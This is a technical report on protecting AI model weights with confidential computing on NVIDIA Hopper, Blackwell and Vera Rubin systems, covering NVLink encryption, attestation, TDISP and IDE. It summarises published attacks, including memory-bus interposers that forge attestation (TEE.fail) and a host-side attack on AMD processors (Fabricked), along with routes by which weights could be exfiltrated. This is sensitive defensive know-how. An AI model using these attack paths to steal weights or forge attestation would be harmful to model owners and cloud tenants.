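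GPUBreach reports values that NVIDIA's driver doesn't check, including some in the queue of messages from the GSP. In the paper's attack, a compromised GPU supplied false values, but in confidential mode the host itself can write to the memory that holds the queue. If the driver in the confidential VM trusted an unprotected value there, the host might be able to corrupt the VM's kernel, which would be far worse than reordering commands.

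No published test has shown this, and encryption and authentication of the messages may block it. But Lin and colleagues attacked both driver versions that Gu and colleagues used. Testing whether the driver checks every value it reads from shared memory would be more useful than measuring timing again.

NVIDIA also fixes more ordinary flaws in its drivers, including 14 in a May 2026 update, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The worst, CVE-2026-24187, is a use-after-free bug rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. The software keeps using memory it has already released, which could let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges.

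AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists 595-series Linux drivers before 595.71.05 among those affected. The B300 test machine in Yin and Wang's *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) ran driver 595.58.03 inside its confidential VM, so at least one recent confidential system had an affected driver.

A bug like this is probably more useful to someone who has broken into the serving software than to the host, because exploiting it normally requires running a program in the VM first. An attacker who then took over the kernel driver would have the session keys.

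## Several GPUs, networks and direct device access

On Hopper, the standard form of confidential mode gives a confidential VM only one GPU. At 16 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model in the running example needs two H100s, so it can't run in this mode. Its owner could compress the weights to 8 bits each, or about 70 GB in total, or rent a single GPU with more memory. Much larger models would still need several GPUs, which have to exchange data over links that someone else might be able to monitor.

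NVIDIA's August 2025 release allows several confidential VMs on one server, each with its own GPU. A provider can rent out the GPUs separately, but this setup doesn't help with a model split between two GPUs, because peer-to-peer transfers don't work in this mode.

### Protected PCIe on Hopper

Protected PCIe assigns eight Hopper GPUs, and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them, to one confidential VM. Data between the CPU and the GPUs still travels encrypted through bounce buffers, but data between the GPUs crosses NVLink in plaintext. The mode requires all eight GPUs, so the model in the running example, which has 140 GB of weights, would occupy a server with 640 GB of GPU memory.

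NVIDIA's announcement of the mode gives performance as the reason for leaving NVLink unencrypted, as do Gu and colleagues.

In standard confidential mode, the NVLink firewall keeps other GPUs out of the protected region. NVIDIA's operations guide lists direct access between GPUs as supported in Protected PCIe, so the firewall must let the eight GPUs reach at least part of each other's memory. This is acceptable because all eight belong to the same customer, but an attacker who took control of one GPU might be able to read weights on the other seven.

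Peer-to-peer transfers over PCIe don't work in Protected PCIe mode because they would put plaintext on a bus that the host controls. If GPUs can't reach each other directly, a program can't copy the data through system memory as it could on an ordinary server, and the attempt fails with an error. NVIDIA also supports only its own NCCL library for communication between GPUs in this mode and doesn't let separate processes share GPU memory through CUDA, so some serving software needs changes before it runs.

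### Who could watch the unencrypted links

According to Gu and colleagues, an adversary who can intercept traffic at the NVSwitches, or on their links to the GPUs, may be able to read or alter it. Few of the adversaries in this threat model can intercept that traffic.

The root user and the hypervisor operator control PCIe, but NVLink traffic doesn't cross it. They also hand the switches over to the confidential VM, and attestation covers the configuration of both the switches and the GPUs. To read NVLink traffic, they would probably need a flaw in the switches or their firmware. Another tenant has no GPU on the server. Someone with physical access could try to attach a probe to the circuit board, but each H100 connects to all four switches, so a probe at one switch would probably capture only part of a GPU's traffic.

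Someone who could read NVLink traffic would mostly see intermediate results. When two GPUs split a model's layers between them, each keeps its own share of the weights and sends only the values it has computed. Those values depend on what users have typed, so prompts are at more immediate risk than weights. The weights also cross NVLink if the software loads them onto one GPU and copies them to the others. Someone who recorded enough of a layer's inputs and outputs could, in principle, estimate its weights, but that would be far harder than copying them from memory.

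Unencrypted traffic also lacks the authentication tags that protect a bounce buffer. If someone changed a partial result on its way to another GPU, the model could give wrong answers, and nothing in the protocol would reveal the cause.

### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

Gu and colleagues sketch how GPUs could exchange encrypted data. Each pair of GPUs would share its own keys, so eight GPUs would need keys for 28 pairs. The sender would encrypt the data and write it to a buffer in unprotected GPU memory, and the receiver would copy it out and decrypt it.

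Blackwell seems to use a simpler method. According to an answer in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, Blackwell's NVLink has its own hardware to encrypt and decrypt data at close to full speed. Tests by Asad and Grunseid fit that description, because programs running on one B200 could read another B200's memory directly. Under the scheme that Gu and colleagues sketch, copy engines would presumably have to handle every transfer instead, because the compute engines can't encrypt.

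Asad and Grunseid compared encrypted and unencrypted NVLink on four B200s:

| Test | Encryption off | Encryption on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads by copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Reads by programs on the GPU | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Delay of a small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | about 4 times as long |

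The rates in the top two rows are far above what one GPU can send, so they are presumably totals for the traffic between all pairs of GPUs. In an all-reduce, every GPU contributes a partial result and receives the total. In an all-to-all, every GPU sends different data to each of the others. Asad and Grunseid put the loss for both operations at about 10%, but the rates they report work out to the higher losses shown in the table.

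The longer delay for small writes matters most for mixture-of-experts models, whose sub-networks may be on different GPUs.

How much of this reaches the user depends on how the operator divides the model. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across GPUs, as in the running example, and needs an all-reduce over and over. Other methods give each GPU whole sub-networks or separate requests. Asad and Grunseid tested two models with answers of 256 tokens and prompts of increasing length:

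| Prompt length | MiniMax-M2.7, attention layers split between GPUs | Qwen3.5-397B, attention layers not split |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 9.0% | 11.1% |
| 8,000 tokens | 12.6% | 8.3% |
| 16,000 tokens | 11.4% | 2.2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 14.5% | 1.9% |

The percentages are the loss of output in confidential mode. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ and one ran on four GPUs and the other on eight. Still, one would expect these opposite trends if encrypting the all-reduce is the main cause of the loss. Long prompts don't always cause a large loss in a model split across GPUs. With 32,000-token prompts, 2,048-token answers and the usual performance settings, MiniMax-M2.7 showed no measurable loss.

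Operators can also use fewer GPUs. On four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 produced 94% as much output as on eight, and the relative performance loss from confidential mode was about half as large.

### When encrypted NVLink became available

NVIDIA described this feature before customers could use it. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur presented encrypted NVLink for up to eight Blackwell GPUs as a current mode, but NVIDIA's release notes from that month listed only single-GPU support for Blackwell. A user in the forum thread assigned eight GPUs to a confidential VM and found that NVLink didn't appear. The reply was that a later release would add support, and the thread ends with a report of a working eight-GPU B200 system on driver 590.

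By July 2026, NVIDIA listed the HGX B200 and HGX B300, its eight-GPU server boards, as supporting the feature. Its *Supported Platforms* page for confidential containers, a way of running each group of containers in its own confidential VM, gives the options by model (NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*):

| Hardware | GPUs in one confidential VM | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 PCIe card | 1 | None |
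| HGX H100 and H200 | 1, or 8 in Protected PCIe | Plaintext over NVLink |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | 1 | None |
| HGX B200 and B300 | 1 or several | Encrypted over NVLink |

Version 1.1.0 added support for the B300, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the same software. This container set-up also requires the operator to assign all of a server's GPUs to one confidential VM, so a customer who needs two GPUs has to take the whole server.

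### Why GPUDirect RDMA doesn't work

With GPUDirect RDMA, a network card reads GPU memory through BAR1. In confidential mode, the GPU's firewall blocks these reads, as it does for any other outside device. If it allowed them, the GPU would have to send plaintext over a bus the host can monitor, to a card the host can configure.

Direct reads by a network card wouldn't be useful even if the GPU encrypted the data it returned. The GPU shares keys only with its own confidential VM, so the network card couldn't decrypt the data. The card could forward the ciphertext to another server, but the GPU there shares different keys with a different VM and couldn't decrypt it either.

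NVIDIA's software enforces the same boundary. According to the operations guide, a program can't pass a GPU memory handle outside the trusted area, and a network driver needs a handle of this kind before it can register a buffer.

This blocks one route to the weights, because no region of protected GPU memory can have an RDMA key to steal or guess. The network card can't access the VM's private memory either, so a stolen key gives access only to shared memory, where the VM should keep nothing in plaintext.

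### The detour between servers

Without a direct route, data between GPUs in different servers passes through both CPUs. Asad and Grunseid describe the path as GPU to CPU to CPU to GPU. With encryption at each stage, it looks like this:

1. The sending GPU's copy engine encrypts the data and writes it to a bounce buffer.
2. The sending VM decrypts the data into its private memory.
3. The VM encrypts the data again for the network and places it in a shared buffer for the network card.
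4. The network card sends the ciphertext to the other server's card, which writes it to shared memory there.
5. The receiving VM copies the ciphertext into private memory and decrypts it.
6. The receiving VM encrypts the data for its own GPU, whose copy engine fetches and decrypts it.

The data is encrypted and decrypted three times, and the CPUs take part each time. RDMA software normally relies on pinned system memory for speed, but the GPU can't use pinned memory in a confidential VM.

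Asad and Grunseid's figures for a single B200 allow an estimate for this path, which they didn't measure. In the running example, one user's key-value cache for a long context takes up 40 GB. A network link of 400 Gbit/s carries 50 GB/s, so a direct transfer would take 0.8 seconds. In confidential mode, data left a B200 at up to 10.9 GB/s and entered at up to 10.2 GB/s. If the software overlaps all the stages, the slowest one limits the speed and the transfer takes about 4 seconds. If each stage waits for the previous one to finish, the transfer takes more than 8 seconds.

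The detour adds less delay on a slower network. At the 92 Gbit/s of NVIDIA's example test, even a direct transfer would take 3.5 seconds. Splitting the cache among eight GPUs would also help, because each GPU has its own encrypted channel to the CPU. Together they could move about 80 GB/s, which would make the network the bottleneck, provided that the CPUs could encrypt the network traffic fast enough.

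Services that frequently make such transfers could slow down the most. In a design called prefill/decode disaggregation, one group of servers processes users' prompts and another generates the answers, so the key-value cache has to move between them for every request. Asad and Grunseid call this a harder integration problem in confidential mode. *The Serialized Bridge* found that restoring a cache from a confidential VM to its own GPU can take more than twice as long as usual, and a transfer between servers has to pass between a confidential VM and its GPU at both ends.

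Splitting individual layers between servers would be worse, because the delay of each exchange matters more than the transfer rate. A 70-billion-parameter Llama has 80 layers and typically needs two exchanges per layer, or 160 per token. If each exchange starts a copy on both servers, and starting a copy takes the same extra 12 microseconds as launching a program, this would add almost 4 milliseconds per token, before counting the encryption or the network.

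An operator can avoid most of this by giving each server a consecutive block of whole layers, so that data crosses the network only when it passes from one block to the next. Asad and Grunseid note that this arrangement, called pipeline parallelism, creates little traffic between GPUs. If a model fits within one server, the simplest choice is to keep it there.

### How TDISP and IDE admit a device

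Bounce buffers exist because the CPU doesn't trust the GPU with the confidential VM's private memory. Two PCIe standards offer a way to establish that trust. TDISP governs how a device joins and leaves a confidential VM, and IDE encrypts and authenticates traffic on the PCIe link.

Each side needs a component that the VM can trust. On the CPU side, this is the TEE security manager (TSM). "TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, a general term that includes confidential VMs. Inside the device, it is the device security manager (DSM). The process that Gu and colleagues describe runs roughly as follows:

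1. The host assigns the device to a confidential VM and contacts the DSM using SPDM, the protocol that NVIDIA's driver already uses to authenticate a GPU.
2. The device proves its identity with a certificate and reports measurements of its firmware.
3. The TSM compares this evidence with its security policy and with a list of measurements that the manufacturer expects.
4. The TSM and the device set up keys for IDE, and the link between them becomes encrypted.
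5. The device locks its configuration so that the host can't change it after the check.
6. The confidential VM receives the evidence and decides whether to accept the device.
7. If it accepts, the device can use DMA on the private memory that the VM has opened to it.

The host starts this process but can't complete it alone. If the host swaps in a different device or loads altered firmware, the evidence should reveal the change before any private data moves.

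Loading a block of weights then takes far fewer steps than with a bounce buffer. The GPU's copy engine sends a request to read the VM's private memory. A marker called the T-bit identifies the request as trusted, and IDE prevents anyone on the link from forging it. The IOMMU confirms that this GPU may read this page. The CPU's memory controller decrypts the page, and the contents travel to the GPU over the encrypted link. Software doesn't have to encrypt anything or make an extra copy.

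The same mechanism could give the VM alone access to protected memory through the BAR windows. The GPU currently blocks even the trusted driver's reads of that memory. IDE would keep the replies secret, and the T-bit would stop the host from passing off its own requests as the driver's.

Direct access could also remove several of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found, because the driver could keep its queues and completion signals in private memory, where the host can't read them. Someone with a probe on the link could still measure the volume and timing of the traffic.

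Nertney and Mandakolathur specify that the CPU and GPU must both support TDISP and IDE. Any PCIe switch between them must also be able to pass encrypted packets through, so an older switch could rule out the feature even if the CPU and GPU support it.

### Intel TDX Connect and AMD SEV-TIO

On an ordinary server, the host's kernel writes the IOMMU's tables. If the kernel kept full control of them after a device was allowed to access a confidential VM's private memory, it could redirect the device's reads and writes to the wrong pages. Intel and AMD have each extended their confidential VMs to deal with this.

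In Intel's extension, TDX Connect, the TDX module (the trusted Intel software that manages confidential VMs) takes over translating a device's addresses to private memory. The IOMMU enforces those translations and lets only devices assigned to a VM access that VM's private memory. Before a device gets this access, it must become part of the VM's trusted computing base, the set of components whose failure could break the VM's security.

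With AMD's extension, SEV-TIO, the IOMMU decides what each device may reach by checking a Secure Device Table, which records the device's security status. A device can access private memory by DMA once the guest has established that it trusts the device.

Both designs have the same effect for the owner of the weights. The host can still withhold or disconnect a device, but it can no longer decide alone which device reads the VM's memory.

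### What an admitted network card can do

Admitting only the GPU to the confidential VM would speed up loading, but data between servers would still have to pass through the CPUs. Restoring GPUDirect RDMA requires admitting the network card too. Asad and Grunseid expect a platform that supports TDISP for both devices to allow direct transfers inside the trust boundary. The card's request could travel to the CPU and then to the GPU over two encrypted links, or the card and the GPU could share their own keys.

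The owner would then have to trust more than before:

- The card's hardware and firmware could read in plaintext whatever memory the VM and GPU had opened to it. Attestation can identify the firmware, but it can't show that the firmware has no bugs.
- The card's manufacturer would join the CPU and GPU makers as a company whose signing keys must stay secret.
- The RDMA keys would again control access to GPU memory from the network. If a card generated predictable keys, as Tsai and Zhang found on older models, that weakness would now be inside the protected area.
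- IDE protects the data only as far as the card. The card or the software would have to encrypt it again before it left the server.

It also matters who manages the network card. Cloud providers often run their management software on cards that have their own processors and operating systems, such as NVIDIA's BlueField. If a confidential VM admitted such a card while the provider's software controlled the data path, the provider would again be inside the VM's trust boundary. StorageReview describes ASTRA, a feature of the new BlueField-4, as a single control point for provisioning and isolating large AI systems. The VM's owner would need to know who controls ASTRA and whether it can access data in plaintext.

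An owner who doesn't need fast transfers between servers may therefore prefer to leave the network card outside. The card then handles only ciphertext, as it does today, and a fault in it can't expose the weights.

### What ships in December 2026

NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about direct access. Nertney and Mandakolathur's August 2025 paper presents TDISP and IDE as an alternative to bounce buffers for Blackwell, given a compatible CPU and "supported firmware and driver releases". Later in the same paper, they place that alternative in the future. The evidence from actual releases supports the later passage:

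| Date | Software | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | NVIDIA driver 580 | Bounce buffers in every mode that NVIDIA lists |
| By early 2026 | NVIDIA driver 590 | Only bounce buffers on Hopper and Blackwell, according to Gu and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Linux 6.19 | First support for authenticating devices and encrypting PCIe links |
| June 2026 | NVIDIA driver 595.71.05 | Bounce buffers on a B200; Asad and Grunseid describe the hardware and driver support for TDISP as not yet shipping |

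Asad and Grunseid's server ran Linux 7.0.9, which is newer than 6.19, so kernel support alone was not enough to provide direct access. NVIDIA's July 2026 test of a B300 used the same driver release as that server. NVIDIA blamed part of the slowdown on the lower transfer rate from CPU to GPU, which one would expect if bounce buffers were still in use.

A driver released since then could have changed this. But in early December 2026, NVIDIA's product page for confidential computing mentioned neither TDISP nor GPUDirect RDMA, which the company would have good reason to advertise if it supported them. Anyone planning a deployment now should assume that Hopper and Blackwell systems use bounce buffers and can't use GPUDirect RDMA in confidential mode, unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise for the exact combination of CPU, GPU, firmware and driver.

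### Vera Rubin

NVIDIA's newest platform, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends protection from one server to a rack. NVIDIA describes the platform's 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the links between them as a single security domain. By June 2026, NVIDIA was describing the chips as in full production. StorageReview and VentureBeat report that the system encrypts every bus, but their articles cover NVIDIA's launch and include no hardware tests.

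If the design works as NVIDIA describes, a model could use up to 72 GPUs without routing traffic between them through the network. That would help very large models more than a faster bounce buffer would, but it wouldn't help a model or service that spans several racks. The rack also contains ConnectX-9 network cards and BlueField-4 processors. NVIDIA's description of the security domain includes only the GPUs, the CPUs and the interconnects, so it doesn't establish that a network card can read protected GPU memory.

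NVIDIA's documentation now also describes confidential computing without virtual machines. An AI company rents a dedicated server and runs the host's operating system itself. The hardware's owner is outside the trust boundary, but NVIDIA states that the company's own host software and administrators remain trusted. This suits a company whose main worry is the data centre's owner, but an intruder who gains root on the company's host is inside the trust boundary. A confidential VM is meant to keep out the host's root user as well.

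### Accelerators from other companies

Large AI companies run their models on other chips besides NVIDIA's. According to elsiejang1's post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Anthropic also uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and OpenAI has made agreements with AMD and Broadcom. The post warns that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them.

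According to the same post, published no later than April 2026, Google's TPUs didn't yet support confidential computing. This claim comes from a newsletter rather than from Google and may be out of date, so an owner should confirm it with Google before relying on it.

SEV-TIO is a feature of AMD's CPUs, so it doesn't show that AMD's GPUs can protect their memory from the host. It lets a confidential VM admit a device, but the device must have its own DSM, support link encryption, and block the host from its memory. Amazon's chips would need equivalent protections, whether or not they used the same standards. A confidential VM on the CPU doesn't protect weights that are in plaintext on an accelerator whose memory the host can still read.

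## When the protection depends on attestation, the guest and physical security

Confidential mode protects the weights only if the host has turned it on, and the host is who the owner of the weights wants to keep out. A remote owner can't tell from the model's behavior whether the windows into GPU memory are closed, because the model loads and answers users either way. The owner therefore has to keep the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only after getting evidence that the GPU is in confidential mode.

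Attestation evidence is of little use if an attacker controls the confidential VM, because that VM is allowed to read the GPU's protected memory. If an attacker can forge the evidence, it is useless. In 2025, researchers forged the CPU's part of it with equipment that cost under $1,000.

### How a GPU proves its mode

NVIDIA burns a private key into each GPU during manufacture. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU signs its attestation reports with a second key, which it derives at start-up from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The permanent key signs the second key's certificate.

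A verifier, the program that checks the evidence, then works through these steps:

1. The verifier collects five certificates. The GPU supplies one for the reporting key and one for its permanent key. NVIDIA's driver supplies the other three, which lead up to NVIDIA's root certificate.
2. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false one.
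3. The verifier checks each signature and asks an online NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
4. The verifier requests the attestation report and checks its signature. The report has 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware.
5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of the expected hashes for those versions, known as reference values.
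6. The verifier compares the two sets. A single mismatch is enough for the GPU to fail.

If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work. NVIDIA warns operators not to clear this mark later, because the driver would then fail to load and they would have to reset the whole virtual machine.

Passing attestation shows that the GPU is genuine, runs firmware NVIDIA has approved, and has the correct confidential-mode values for the settings NVIDIA chose to measure. It doesn't show that the firmware is free of bugs, and the measurements don't cover every register. The owner also relies on NVIDIA, which makes the chip, publishes the expected values and runs the revocation service. The host carries the network traffic to that service and could block it, so a careful verifier treats a missing answer as a failure.

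Attestation can also fail for harmless reasons. Some Hopper GPUs permanently turn off a faulty memory channel, which changes their measurements. Drivers older than 550.127.05 don't account for the change and report a mismatch, which NVIDIA says is not a security vulnerability. Operators who see such false alarms may get used to ignoring them. Updating the driver fixes the problem, so operators don't need to skip the check.

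### From evidence to key

The GPU's report covers only the GPU. The decryption key goes to the confidential VM, so the owner also needs evidence from the CPU that the VM is genuine and runs the expected software. NVIDIA says its remote attestation service checks the GPU's report and the CPU's evidence together. A verifier can also run inside the VM, but then the owner needs the CPU's evidence to show that nobody has modified the verifier.

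NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes Trustee, open-source software that links the check to the release of the key. One part stores the reference values and another compares the evidence with them. A third, the key broker, receives requests from the VM and releases a key only if the policy allows it. By default, Trustee rejects any client that hasn't presented valid evidence.

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes an arrangement in which the model's provider supplies a signed container image and an encrypted model. The server can store and move the encrypted files, but only the protected environment receives the key.

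If the cloud company runs both the server and the key broker, it decides whether its own evidence is good enough. So the owner should run the broker, or choose an operator that has no control over the servers.

### What happens when the host picks the wrong mode

Suppose the owner compresses the 70-billion-parameter model to 8 bits per parameter, so that its 70 GB of weights fit on one H100, and pays a provider for confidential computing. The provider instead starts an ordinary virtual machine and leaves the GPU's confidential mode off, either deliberately or because a script failed.

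If the owner's broker requires attestation evidence, the virtual machine can't provide any, so the broker doesn't release the key. The 70 GB on the provider's disk stays encrypted, and the owner's service won't start.

If the owner has stored the key in the virtual machine's image, or sends it to any server that requests it, the model loads even without the protection. The serving software may behave the same as it would in the protected set-up, because NVIDIA designed confidential mode to run most programs without changes. But the host can read the weights through BAR1. At the speed NVIDIA measured for CPU reads on a V100, reading 70 GB takes just over two minutes.

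| Mode the host chose | The owner checks first | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| Off | The evidence is missing or invalid, and the owner keeps the key | The model runs, and the host can read the weights |
| Developer tools | Attestation fails and identifies the mode | The model runs with the performance counters open, and possibly with debugging access |
| On | Attestation passes, and the VM receives the key | The GPU's firewall is up, but the owner can't distinguish this case from the other two |

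According to NVIDIA's 2025 release notes, a user can set the ready mark by hand without looking at any evidence, so the mark doesn't replace the attestation check.

A GPU could realistically be in the wrong mode by mistake. For its confidential container software, NVIDIA requires administrators to configure every GPU on a server for confidential computing. An administrator who replaces a card and forgets to set its mode could leave the server with a mix of modes, which NVIDIA doesn't support.

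NVIDIA's advice on how often to run attestation varies. Its 2026 article on inference performance describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, while the 2025 release notes recommend regular attestation. One check is mostly enough for the GPU's mode, because changing the mode requires a reset that erases the memory. Later checks can reveal that NVIDIA has since revoked a certificate, but they are unlikely to reveal an intruder who gets into the VM after start-up and leaves the measured components unchanged.

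### Anyone with root in the confidential VM

The GPU's firewall blocks outside access to the weights, but the confidential VM holds the session keys and controls the GPU. Someone with root in the VM can take over the serving program and use it to copy the weights out through the encrypted bounce buffers, without accessing a BAR from outside the VM.

Copying 140 GB of weights by this route takes about 13 seconds at the 10.9 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured on a B200.

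An intruder with root may not need the GPU, because the key broker delivered the decryption key to the VM. The intruder could look for the key in the VM's memory and use it to decrypt the files.

Root access in the VM can come from several directions:

- An administrator may have a remote login.
- The company that built the image may have left itself a way in.
- Monitoring and debugging tools often run with full rights, and cloud companies commonly add management software of their own to the images they offer.
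- In a Kubernetes cluster, an administrator can normally open a shell in a running container unless the protected environment refuses.
- An outsider may break in through a bug in the serving software and then use a second bug, such as the driver flaw CVE-2026-24187, to gain higher privileges.

Attestation helps with some of these because it identifies the image that the VM started from, so a host can't swap in another without detection. But a hash doesn't show whether an image is safe. If the provider built the image and the owner approved its hash without inspecting the image, attestation will correctly confirm that the provider's software is running, even if it contains a back door. The same is true of a driver that the owner didn't choose.

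NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* gives an example of a locked-down guest on a Dell server with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards. The guest has no SSH service for remote logins and no root shell. It accepts web requests only from an approved gateway and has no general internet access. Someone must register the guest image's hash as a reference value before the broker releases a production key. NVIDIA makes the model provider and the VM platform owner jointly responsible for the image.

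This removes the easy ways in for administrators, but it also means nobody can log in to find out why when something goes wrong with the model. Operators will probably want a second image with debugging tools, which is reasonable as long as its hash is never added to the list of those approved to receive production keys.

Model weights are harder to protect from a customer who hosts the model. Suppose an AI company licenses its model to a bank, which runs it in its own data centre. The bank is then the host, and its engineers may expect root access to the virtual machine. If the AI company grants it, confidential mode can still keep other tenants out, but it can't protect the weights from the bank.

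### TEE.fail

Even a careful check of a locked-down guest fails if someone else can sign the CPU's evidence. The CPU encrypts a confidential VM's private memory, which is stored in ordinary memory modules on the motherboard. Someone with physical access to the server can fit an interposer, a small board between a module and its socket, and record everything that passes through it.

Earlier work put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe one for DDR5, the current type of server memory, that cost less than $1,000. They built it from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They tested the attack on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 server processors, and first disclosed it in October 2025. The attack also requires control of the host's operating system, which a hostile provider already has.

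The interposer sees only ciphertext, but the encryption has a weakness. For each 16-byte block, Intel's method, AES-XTS, computes

*C* = AES(*K*, *P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*,

where *P* is the plaintext, *C* is the ciphertext, *K* is the key and *T* is a value that depends on the memory address and a second key. Nothing in the formula changes with time. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the bus twice, and an observer can recognise the repetition without knowing the key. The bounce buffers between the VM and the GPU don't have this problem, because their encryption uses a new counter value for every message.

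Intel's earlier protection on client hardware was stronger but covered at most 512 MB of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's server processors moved to deterministic encryption to cover up to 1 TB.

Three results matter here:

- On a fully updated Intel machine, the team recovered a key that vouches for the keys behind TDX attestation reports. SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting part of a program, relies on the same key. With it, the team could sign any report it liked, for either technology.
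- On an AMD machine, they recovered signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential VM. AMD's newest processors hide a VM's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but that doesn't hide it from a device on the memory bus.
- From Secret, a blockchain system that uses SGX, they took an application's private key directly, without first breaking attestation. Repairing attestation alone would therefore not be enough.

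None of these results includes a copy of a model's weights. Intel describes the technique as building a dictionary for low-entropy data, meaning data with few likely values. Weights vary much more, so reading them directly from the memory bus would probably be far harder than recovering a signing key. But an attacker can use a stolen signing key to get the weights indirectly.

Reports differ on how long the attack takes. An account quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls it a "three-minute attack", while the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says about 15 minutes. The figures may cover different stages, but both are short enough for a technician to carry out the attack during a maintenance visit.

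### What a forged CPU report does to GPU attestation

Chuang and colleagues took a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own, without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU. Together with forged TDX evidence, it passed the checks of two applications that relied on dstack, Phala Network's software kit for running containers under TDX. One application hosts Jupyter programming notebooks, and the other is an interface to a language model. Both were running without any protection.

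This probably works because a GPU's report shows only that a real GPU in confidential mode somewhere has answered. Software in the confidential VM connects that GPU to the VM by opening an encrypted session with it, and the CPU's report shows that this software can be trusted. Once an attacker can forge the CPU's report, nothing reliable links the GPU to the machine requesting the key.

In the running example, the owner's broker would receive a valid signature from Intel's system, the expected measurements, and a valid report from an H100. It would then send the decryption key, and the attacker could decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer. The GPU's firewall would still work, but it couldn't protect the weights because they were never on the GPU's machine.

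The team could also use the stolen key to sign false reports on any CPU, not just the one it came from. One badly guarded server could therefore undermine the checks of every owner who accepts valid Intel reports from any machine.

The obvious defence is to accept attestation reports only from hardware in trusted locations. Chuang and colleagues report that, since their disclosure, some services have begun to verify that the hardware is in a secure cloud data centre. Some are adding lists of individual CPUs known to be in safe places. These services are mostly blockchain networks, which let strangers contribute servers. An AI company renting from a large cloud provider is in a better position because it can ask which CPUs it will be given.

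Such a list stops a report forged with a key from outside the approved set, but not an employee of the provider who opens an approved server. The researchers advise that users must be able to trust their cloud, which restores some of the reliance on the provider that confidential computing was meant to remove.

### The replies from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. Intel also told the researchers that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption engine, so a real fix needs new hardware. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP and says AMD plans no mitigations.

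CyberInsider reports that NVIDIA and other companies acknowledged the findings after the researchers notified them. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published its own reply.

Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat these technologies are supposed to address. The chip makers can answer that they documented the limit in advance and designed their server products for data centres with trustworthy operators. Both points are fair, but the marketing implies more protection than the documents support. NVIDIA writes that its confidential container software removes the host operating system and hypervisor "from the trust equation". That is reasonable as a description of the host's software, but it doesn't cover a person with physical access to the server's memory modules.

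TEE.fail wasn't the only physical attack reported. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* respond to two others.

| Attack | Hardware affected | What it achieved | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretap and Battering RAM (2025) | Intel third-generation Xeon with DDR4 memory | Attacked SGX with an interposer | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel fourth-generation Xeon to Xeon 6, and AMD Zen 5, with DDR5 memory | Recovered attestation and signing keys | Out of scope; no fix planned by AMD |
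| Physical memory aliasing | AMD processors with SEV-SNP | Could expose or alter a confidential VM's data | Out of scope; no fix planned |
| Code execution on AMD's security processor | Several AMD EPYC series, including the 7003 and 9004 | Could let an attacker run code on the processor that manages SEV-SNP | Out of scope, but AMD released fixes from December 2025 |

AMD fixed the last of these even though it was "out of scope", probably because firmware could repair it, unlike the others.

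### Fabricked, an attack that needs no physical access

Guarding the provider's buildings is not enough to protect AMD servers that remain vulnerable to Fabricked, an attack published in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, Fabricked gives a malicious host full read and write access to a confidential VM's memory. It exploits how the processor's internal connections route memory requests during start-up. The attack worked every time, needed no code inside the VM, and could also forge the reports that tenants use to check the system.

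For the weights, a host that can read the VM's private memory is a worse problem than a leak through the GPU's PCIe windows. That memory holds the weights and their decryption key before the weights go to the GPU, so the host has no reason to attack the GPU's firewall.

Gu and colleagues cite other recent flaws in SEV-SNP and TDX and stress the need for timely firmware and microcode updates. An owner's policy should therefore refuse CPUs with outdated firmware as well as GPUs in the wrong mode. This check works only if the attestation evidence is genuine, so if a flaw also lets an attacker forge that evidence, the owner needs some other assurance that the provider has applied the fix.

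### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

TEE.fail succeeded against memory modules that plug into the motherboard. Whether the GPU's own memory is exposed in the same way depends on the model, and the name "Blackwell" covers two very different cases.

| GPU | Where the memory is | Encryption of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | HBM, inside the GPU's package | No; the GPU's memory holds plaintext |
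| B200 (Blackwell) | HBM, inside the GPU's package | NVIDIA's release notes don't mention any |
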